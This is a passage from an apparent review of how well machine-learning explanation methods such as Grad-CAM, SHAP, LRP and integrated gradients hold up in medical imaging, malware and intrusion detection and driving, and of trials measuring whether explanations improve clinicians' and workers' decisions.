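Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to the explanations themselves. We can judge whether an explanation is accurate only if it has a definite meaning, and a list of attributions does not. A reader might take it to mean that the score would fall if the top features were removed, that those features alone are enough to produce the score, or that each number predicts the effect of changing that feature. Requiring explanations to be faithful does not determine which of these readings is right.

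They therefore ask anyone who tests an explanation to state and justify three choices: what the explanation is supposed to mean, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the results into one score. The justification should come from the explanation's form, the rules for its use, and its purpose. They show that eight existing measures fit this scheme. The scheme covers attributions and selected features, but not tests such as ROAR that change the model.

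Shanklin and colleagues use the credit notice as their worked case. The notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short, and the official interpretation of the US rules gives, as one example, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the comparison should be with someone who was only just approved, but they leave open how to treat features that raise the score only in combination. The Wells Fargo method allows this comparison, although its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile for each feature.

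Choosing a test to suit the explanation's purpose is sensible, and it would settle some disputes about the alarm. A doctor deciding whether to drain the fluid needs an explanation that does well when only the fluid is removed. But a developer could still try several tests and then find a purpose to suit the one with the best result, so developers should choose the test before they see the results.

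### When methods disagree with each other

Users face the same difficulty when two explanation methods give different answers for one prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed data scientists about what they count as a disagreement. They then checked whether widely used methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same signs. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners often resolved the disagreements with rules of thumb.

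Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey suggests why. Its 34 respondents reported using 16 attribution techniques. About 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29% because rigorous research supported it.

Schuster and Boge consider agreement between several explanation methods a good sign, but not enough to justify trusting the explanation, because all the methods may be wrong in the same way. They say each method should first give consistent explanations across related cases. The alarm shows how methods can share an error. The gradient and the basic rule of LRP both give our patient (0, 0), but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that neither finding mattered. The two methods agree because the same saturated unit blocks them both, so the second result adds almost no evidence to the first.

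### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no attribution method that is both complete and linear can reliably show what would happen if a feature changed. Linear here means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

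Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the score, and applies a rule to the feature's attribution to decide. The theorem states that no such rule can guarantee better accuracy than random guessing across all the models the user might be facing. For example, a rule guaranteed to detect a falling score at least 80% of the time can't be guaranteed to detect a rising one more than 20% of the time. A user could match that by ignoring the attribution and answering "falling" at random 80% of the time.

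The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true when the baseline is a black image or the training data. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this condition.

When a model uses a single finding, completeness forces that finding's attribution to equal the patient's score minus the baseline score. Suppose two models both score 0 when the finding is absent and 0.8 when its strength is 0.5. At 0.5, one model's score is still rising, while the other's peaked at 0.4 and is falling. The attribution is 0.8 for both, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether a little more of the finding would raise or lower the score. With many features, Bilodeau and colleagues can similarly give a feature any attribution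 they choose by changing the model far from the input, without altering its behaviour nearby.

Attributions for linear models remain informative despite the theorem. The plain gradient, which is not complete, still correctly describes very small changes, and integrated gradients still divides the difference from the baseline as defined. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the fluid's share of 1/3 that our patient would have a lower score with less fluid. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made a similar inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result.

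A guarantee that must hold for every possible model is a strict standard, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of tables and images, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had indicated which way the model's score would change, or whether it would change much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images. The image features were single pixels, so this is weaker evidence about whole regions, which radiologists usually care about.

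They advise defining the question precisely, then running the model many times on inputs altered to answer it. For example, one can test whether a watermark affects a prediction by changing the watermark and recording the score. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same when they swapped the markers between two X-rays.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

A direct experiment works only if someone already suspects the watermark. Explanations would be especially valuable if they could reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of. LIME's explanations helped students notice the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf photographs, but snow is easy to see and name.

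In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the user does not know what artefact a model relies on. They planted artefacts in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and checked whether attributions, concept activation vectors and rankings of influential training examples would reveal the artefact to such a user. The methods were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

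A suspicious map is therefore a reason to run an experiment, and an unremarkable one is poor evidence that a model has no shortcuts. It is even weaker evidence if the presenter has something to hide, because people can manipulate explanations.

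## How the methods perform on medical data, malware detection and driving

Researchers developed most explanation methods on photographs of everyday objects. X-rays, heartbeat recordings, program files and road scenes have a different structure, so a method that works on those photographs may fail on them. The ways to check an explanation also differ by field. In medicine, researchers can compare an explanation map with the places where specialists look for a disease. In security, they mostly remove features and see how the detector's output changes. In driving, they can move or cover part of the scene and see whether the car would steer differently.

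### Chest X-rays

In 2022, a Stanford team compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. Three others outlined the same findings separately, which showed how closely radiologists agree. The team measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. It also recorded the hit rate, how often a saliency map's highest-valued pixel fell inside the reference outline.

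Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76% lower than the radiologists'. The radiologists did not agree perfectly either. Their highest average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart, and Grad-CAM matched the reference better than they did on two findings.

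A map that misses the finding may still show correctly what the model relied on. The classifier recognised support devices, such as drains and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest pixel fell on a device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place, or the network may have relied on something else, such as signs of recent surgery. In the second case, the map would have exposed a fault in the model, and a hospital that dismissed the map as inaccurate could have missed that fault.

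Overlap with an outline cannot distinguish these two cases. Painting out the device and rerunning the network would help, although an unchanged score could also mean that the rest of the image contained enough evidence.

### Breast scans and the choice of replacement

Deletion tests do not need outlines, but their results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect on breast MRI scans, using a transformer that classified each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. They deleted patches in the order each saliency method ranked them and averaged the network's confidence across the deletions. A lower average means the method ranked the important patches higher.

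They replaced patches with black, with white, or with the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer leave a patch out of its calculations, so that no artificial pixels are needed. Some of the results were:

| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
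| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. The top two methods swap places between columns, but the differences are far smaller than the margins of error. The black column is more worrying because HiResCAM looks slightly worse there than deleting patches at random, although it is clearly better than random with attention masking. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, so a black patch probably disturbed the network wherever it was. A hospital that tested only with black patches might conclude that none of these methods worked.

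Poolpol and colleagues also found that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from targeting a specific class. Raw attention maps are the same for every class, so for a fair comparison the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score with attention masking then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. The network classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, so these rankings might change with a more accurate model.

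### Heartbeats

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line with tall spikes and nearly flat stretches. Clinical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat doctors should inspect for each condition. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) used these guidelines to score 13 gradient-based methods. They trained four networks, each for one heart condition. For each method, they measured how much of the positive relevance fell in the part specified by the guidelines and averaged the result over many recordings.

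For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, doctors inspect the ST segment, a low stretch between two peaks. Random maps put 38.1% of their relevance there, integrated gradients put 29.0%, and LRP with the ε rule put only 4.6%. To compare conditions, the researchers rescaled these shares so that chance is 0% and a perfect match is 100%:

normalised coverage = (coverage − random coverage) / (100% − random coverage)

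For LRP on ischaemia, this gives (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1), or about −54%. But the same method reached 96% on right bundle branch block, an electrical fault that appears in the tallest part of the heartbeat. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one of the four conditions.

Gumpfer and colleagues attribute the failures largely to how the methods calculate relevance. Many multiply a gradient by the height of the signal, or by its distance from a baseline, so a nearly flat stretch receives little relevance even if the network relies on it heavily. A variant called SIGN multiplies by +1 or −1 instead of the height. With this change, LRP put 63.8% of its relevance in the ST segment and had the best worst-case score of all the methods.

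The researchers acknowledge that agreement with a guideline measures plausibility. The two versions of LRP measure different things, so one model could account for both 4.6% and 63.8%, though the researchers argue otherwise. The ordinary version measures how much of the score comes from the signal's height, so a segment just above zero may contribute little even if the network is very sensitive to it. A cardiologist who wants to know whether the network used the ST segment would probably find the SIGN version more useful. Confirming its result would still require altering the segment and running the network again.

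### Lymph nodes

The most plausible method and the most faithful one can also differ on the same images. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) tested three networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node tissue. Grad-CAM++, which weights each cell of the feature maps separately, matched pathologists' outlines best on the most accurate network, with an average IoU of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for SHAP and 0.38 for Grad-CAM. SHAP came first in a deletion test. Removing the pixels it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability of cancer by an average of 0.61 across all three networks, compared with 0.57 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.44 for Grad-CAM.

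da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work and SHAP for uncertain patches. Speed is a strong reason for this. Grad-CAM++ took 0.06 seconds per patch and SHAP took 14.2. A slide can contain 10,000 patches, so explaining all of them would take about ten minutes with Grad-CAM++ and 39 hours with SHAP. SHAP's lead of 0.04 in the deletion test is also small, since each method's results varied by 0.08 or more from case to case.

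Scoring maps against the outlines may have penalised some accurate ones. A patch counts as cancerous only if there is tumour in its central ninth, so a network can classify it without using tumour near the edges. If an outline includes that outer tumour, a map that correctly leaves it blank scores lower.

The paper also reports that the more accurate networks had maps closer to the outlines, and presents this as indirect evidence that they had learned real signs of cancer. That evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks, all tested on the same collection of images.

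### Malware

Security researchers rarely have anything like a pathologist's outline. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* instead compares six methods by what an analyst would need from them. The researchers rebuilt two detectors of malicious Android apps, one of malicious PDF files, and the code checker VulDeePecker. Averaged over the four systems, the results were:

| Method | Score left as top features are deleted (low is good) | Sparsity (high is good) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per explanation |
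|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

An explanation is sparse when most features have a relevance close to zero. Sparsity matters more in security than in medicine, because an analyst has to read code line by line, while a radiologist can take in a whole heat map at a glance. For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 instructions as clearly relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048.

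The team recommended integrated gradients and LRP, which need access to the network's weights. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP work from randomly altered copies of the input, so their results change from run to run. Some of that instability may come from using too few copies. The team gave LIME and LEMNA 500 copies per explanation, although the largest apps had more than 500,000 instructions. More copies should make the results steadier but the methods slower.

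Random copies also work poorly for explaining harmless apps. Deleting features rarely makes a harmless app look malicious, although deleting a few often makes a malicious app look harmless. The detector therefore gives nearly every copy of a harmless app the same answer, and the surrogate cannot learn which features matter. On one Android detector, only 31% of harmless apps produced even a modest share of copies that the detector classified as malicious. For one of these apps, SHAP returned a list of zeros, which would not help an analyst find out why the detector had let a suspicious app through.

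The better explanations revealed what the detectors had learned. The PDF detector relied mainly on JavaScript, because it appeared in 88% of the malicious files and only 6% of the harmless ones. An attacker might therefore escape detection by hiding the JavaScript. The results for one of the Android detectors were more reassuring. For the GoldDream malware family, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted code that intercepted text messages and phone calls.

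In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) question whether a list of separate features suits program files. They study Windows malware detectors built on decision trees rather than deep networks, but the difficulty comes from the features. Compressing or encrypting a program changes its byte counts, text strings and section sizes at once, and many features therefore reflect the same fact.

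If *m* features reveal the same information and the detector uses only one of them, then under conditional removal the first feature added supplies all the information and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/*m* of the possible orders, so each gets 1/*m* of the credit. A feature worth 0.6 on its own would get only 0.1 if the file's description included five equivalents, although the detector had not changed. When Mohseni and colleagues added redundant features to a standard malware dataset, credit moved away from the features the detector used, closely following this formula.

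They also prove that an unused feature's credit can change sign between datasets. Suppose a malware detector's score depends only on how random a file's bytes look, and rises with randomness. The name of a compression tool then gets positive credit in a collection where that tool's files are more random than average, and negative credit where they are less random than average. Independent removal avoids this but creates files that could not exist.

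Other researchers represent a program as a graph, with jumps connecting blocks of instructions, and explain a detection by highlighting part of the graph. Usually they keep the highest-ranked connections, which can leave an analyst with scattered fragments. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, propose building a connected part of the graph instead, and combining the rankings of the two best explanation methods.

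*Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) objects that such an explanation would highlight a harmless trace left by the compiler if the detector relied on it, but a faithful explanation should do that. The paper instead proposes comparing a model's attention with malicious code that people have labelled by hand. This would help an analyst find the dangerous part of a file, but like the comparison with radiologists' outlines, it tests the model and the explanation together.

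### Network attacks

Intrusion detectors work on records of network traffic, whose fields must follow rules. For example, a record's average packet size cannot exceed its maximum, and certain markers exist only in traffic that uses the TCP protocol. Ordinary explanation methods break these rules when they alter a record. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) changed four methods to follow the rules more closely and compared each with its original version on four traffic datasets.

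LIME changed the most. In six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the ordinary version had found exactly the same top features in every run. With the new version, the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575. The team also measured how well each method's attributions matched the actual changes in a deep network's output when the top features were replaced by average values. A perfect match would score 1:

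| Method | Ordinary version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

A LIME explanation that looked perfectly stable could therefore depend heavily on how the software altered the records. It is less clear that the rules caused the difference, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed LIME's sampling at the same time. For integrated gradients, they changed the baseline and the path but did not ensure that every point on the path was a valid record.

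Speed matters here because there are many alerts to explain. The protocol-aware version of DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation, while the protocol-aware version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds. At those rates, explaining 10,000 alerts would take roughly one minute with DeepLIFT and nearly five hours with LIME.

Other intrusion studies do not settle which method to use. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compared the same four methods on 2,000 alerts and found DeepLIFT the most faithful, with an average correlation of 0.76. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, report that methods with access to the weights score well on robustness and on giving a valid explanation for every input. The second result is partly true by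 definition, because Arreche and Abdallah treat these methods as inherently able to explain every input.

All of these methods may work poorly when a detector has much more evidence than it needs. In tests for *DeepWeave* (2026), deleting the top feature chosen by integrated gradients or SHAP left about 0.9 of a neural detector's original decision. Deleting the top ten left 0.65 for integrated gradients and 0.77 for SHAP. *DeepWeave* is a detector that calculates its answer from logical conditions and shows them as the explanation, much like a rule trace. Deleting its top condition left only 0.13. But this compares two detectors as well as two kinds of explanation, and a detector that relies on two or three conditions will be affected more by losing one than a network that spreads its evidence over dozens of features.

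### Steering networks

The early driving experiments are still useful because they tested the explanation maps by changing the scene. In 2017, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia explained PilotNet, the company's end-to-end steering network. Their method averages the feature maps in each layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two, and repeats this until it reaches the image. The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars, although nobody had labelled these objects for the network.

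To check the maps, the engineers shifted the highlighted pixels sideways and left the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. This is good evidence that the highlighted areas together controlled the steering, but it does not show which of them mattered.

In the same year, Jinkyu Kim and John Canny of the University of California, Berkeley, built a steering network with an attention layer and used about 16 hours of recorded driving. Their software grouped the points with high attention into regions, then covered each region in turn and recalculated the steering. Covering some regions made no real difference, so the software removed them from the attention map. High attention alone therefore did not show that the network had used a region.

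Like occlusion, this test can miss redundant evidence. If a network can follow either the left or the right lane marking, the software could discard both markings.

Many newer driving models take images from several cameras and plan a path for the next few seconds. An attribution explains a single number, so the engineer has to choose one, such as the car's speed or its sideways position two seconds ahead. If the car brakes for a pedestrian and swerves around a parked van, an attribution might highlight the pedestrian for speed and the van for sideways position. An attribution map for the whole path could mix the two.

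### Whether an explanation can arrive in time

A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 30 metres a second. If one forward and backward pass through the network takes 10 milliseconds, the car moves 30 centimetres before a gradient map is ready. Integrated gradients with 20 to 300 points, processed one after another, would take 0.2 to 3 seconds, and the car would travel 6 to 90 metres in that time. The software in the Uber crash had only 1.2 seconds' warning.

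Nvidia's engineers designed their method to be fast, and in their tests it took about 2 milliseconds per image, compared with about 25 for LRP. A driver would have no time to study a heat map just before a crash, so fast maps are more useful to other software. ThirdEye, a research tool from 2022, monitors a simulated car's saliency maps and raises an alarm when they look unusual. Its developers reported that it could predict 98% of failures, up to three seconds in advance. The maps need not be faithful for this to work, as long as they change when the car is in trouble. The tests used a simulator, which is easier to predict than a real road.

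Some recent driving models output a written reason along with the planned path. In October 2025, Nvidia reported that one such model, Alpamayo-R1, ran in 99 milliseconds in road tests. That is fast enough to influence driving, but speed does not show that the reason is accurate. Crash investigators can use slower methods because they do not need an explanation in real time.

### Why one ranking does not transfer

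Grad-CAM matched outlines better than Grad-CAM++ on chest X-rays, but worse on lymph nodes. Da Silva suggests that Grad-CAM++ handles small, scattered pieces of tumour better, which would matter less for an enlarged heart. LRP was among the best methods for malware and the worst for ischaemia. A feature in program code is often either present or absent, whereas a small deviation from zero can be decisive in a heartbeat.

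SHAP came last in the malware comparison and first in the deletion test on lymph nodes, partly because the malware comparison used Kernel SHAP, while da Silva used Deep SHAP, which needs access to the network's weights. A developer who chose SHAP because of the lymph-node result but could not access the detector's weights would need a different algorithm from the one that did well.

The fields also differ in how easy it is to check an explanation by experiment. An engineer with a driving simulator can remove a pedestrian, keep everything else the same and see whether the car still brakes. A security researcher can delete code from a program, but has to make sure the program still runs. A radiologist who wants to know how the network would respond without a tumour has to edit it out of the image, which may introduce other changes.

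## Whether explanations improve the decisions people make

An explanation usually comes with a prediction, which may be useful on its own. One of the 51 medical imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested 35 neurosurgeons. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction added 5.2 percentage points, and the map added another 0.8. Without the prediction-only result, a reader could easily have credited the map with the whole 6-point gain.

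A trial also needs cases in which the model is wrong. An explanation that makes people follow advice more often will look helpful if the model is usually right, even if people get no better at recognising its mistakes. An ideal explanation would reduce both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

### Heat maps for a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps would protect clinicians from a model that had learned a shortcut. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

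Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see heat maps as well. For three of the six patients, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

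On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The difference of about 1.5 points is within the margin of error. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The maps therefore recovered about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is still possible, but the maps clearly did not restore all the lost accuracy.

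According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most of Ribeiro and colleagues' students did notice the snow behind the wolves, but they had been asked to judge the classifier. The clinicians had to diagnose patients, and they saw only three biased cases. A highlighted area outside the lungs helps them only if they know that it is a reason to disregard the prediction.

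Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, that regulatory guidance had suggested using explanations to reduce the harm from biased models, although nobody had established that this worked. This trial is the most direct test of that idea, and its results provide little support for it.

### Heat maps that helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, had more encouraging results. They gave every participant a model's score and randomly chose some to see a heat map too, which isolates the effect of the map. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The researchers mainly measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty cases a person caught and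 the share of sound cases the person passed.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Correct predictions they followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions they overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions they followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions they overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

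With heat maps, the factory workers followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones. The radiologists followed more correct predictions but also more wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose because the model was usually right (on 45 of the 50 X-rays, judging by its error rates). On average, radiologists with heat maps made about 4.4 more correct decisions on those 45 X-rays and about 0.3 fewer on the other five. Radiologists in both groups caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the maps helped only by reducing false alarms, from about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays to about 10.

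The factory task may have suited heat maps better because a worker who looks at the highlighted spot can often see at once whether a component is missing, whereas a faint shadow on an X-ray is still ambiguous even when highlighted. In both experiments, the map also showed people where to look, which the score did not. The gain may have come from this rather than from any insight into the model's reasoning, and a mark from a separate program might have worked as well. The experiments had no group without AI, so they do not show how much the score itself helped.

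*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read the scans three times: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The headline figure is an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis. If a clinician was right 80% of the time, odds of 4 to 1, this would raise the odds to 7.4 to 1, or about 88%. However, the figure compares annotated advice with no advice, and only for cases where the advice was correct. It therefore combines the benefit of the prediction with that of the annotations and leaves out the harm from wrong predictions.

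The underlying study appears to be the one reported in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, which has the same design and also 125 participants. The preprint reports that annotations reduced under-reliance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. This is better evidence that the annotations themselves helped, because people can under-rely on advice only when they receive it.

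They also conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. That depends partly on the study's design, because the advice was correct for 80% of the scans. In every 100 scans, a clinician who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the wrong advice would make eight errors from under-reliance and six from over-reliance. With a less accurate model, the same behaviour could make over-reliance the larger problem.

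### Four formats for skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several explanation formats in one experiment. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Some participants saw only a prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

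In the first part, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was always right on ten of the 12 and wrong on two. On average, AI help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes for each format, in percentage points, were:

| Format | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
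| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Most of the benefit came from the prediction. Each type of explanation increased both the gain when the model was right and the loss when it was wrong, as one would expect if people were just following the model more often. Written explanations increased both the most.

We can estimate how accurate the model must be for a written explanation to be worthwhile. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, then

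added effect = 4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10/12, this is 2.9 points, which matches the table. It falls to zero when *p* is about 58%. That figure is a rough estimate, because the calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate model, and the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. But the calculation shows how the same explanation could look helpful in one trial and harmful in another if the models differed in accuracy.

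In one case, the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The written explanation supported this diagnosis with the standard warning signs, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". GPT-4V was explaining a separate image classifier's answer, so its text could be persuasive without describing anything the classifier had done. Participants were more likely to benefit from written explanations than from the other kinds when dermatologists had rated the explanations poor, which suggests that participants were not judging the quality of the reasons.

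In the second part, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help added 21.5 percentage points on average, with a gain of 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. Zewe writes for MIT, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best with only the prediction, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant.

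Xu and colleagues describe the doctors as resilient because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the model's different wrong diagnosis scores the same as before. In a more informative comparison, 320 medical students did the same task and were more likely to be right only when the model was right, which suggests that training offers some protection.

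Written explanations did help the doctors match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or ask a specialist, even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and asked for a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three types of output from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

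Compared with no AI, the single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, the list by 2.5 and the written reasoning by 12.2. Only the last gain was statistically significant. The reasoning itself added 7.2 points, the difference between its gain and that of the single diagnosis.

Even this comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of better advice. A heat map leaves the model's prediction unchanged, but a language model that writes out its reasoning first may reach a different answer. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases with written reasoning, 75% with the single diagnosis, and 65% with the list if only the first answer counts. A radiologist who follows the advice could gain up to 5 points from the one extra correct case in 20 that written reasoning gave over the single diagnosis, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

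Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was then about 94% with written reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this excludes the cases where the type of help made the most difference. In a separate analysis, they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct, and written reasoning still performed best. The trial is good evidence that asking GPT-4 to reason helped these radiologists, but not that they benefited from reading the reasoning. Whether such reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

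When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses gave that answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so in 25% to 31% of cases, and those who saw written reasoning in 30%. This was unexpected, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they do not settle on one too early. The groups did not all receive wrong advice on the same cases, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

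### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. It was 0.52 when people who had help from AI with explanations were compared with people who had no help, and 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) when they were compared with people who had help from AI alone.

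If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.52 means a random person from the assisted group would outscore a random person from the other group about 64% of the time. For an effect of 0.09, the figure is 52.5%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or excluding participants afterwards. The added effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significantly different from zero. The type of explanation seemed to matter less. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not statistically significant.

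Haag found that five unusual results caused most of the variation and that the others were fairly consistent with one another, which makes it less likely that the small average hides large benefits in some tasks and harm in others. The average combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it does not show whether people became better at telling them apart. Haag included only decisions that people could get right or wrong, and excluded trials in which the same people worked under several conditions, as in the brain-scan study.

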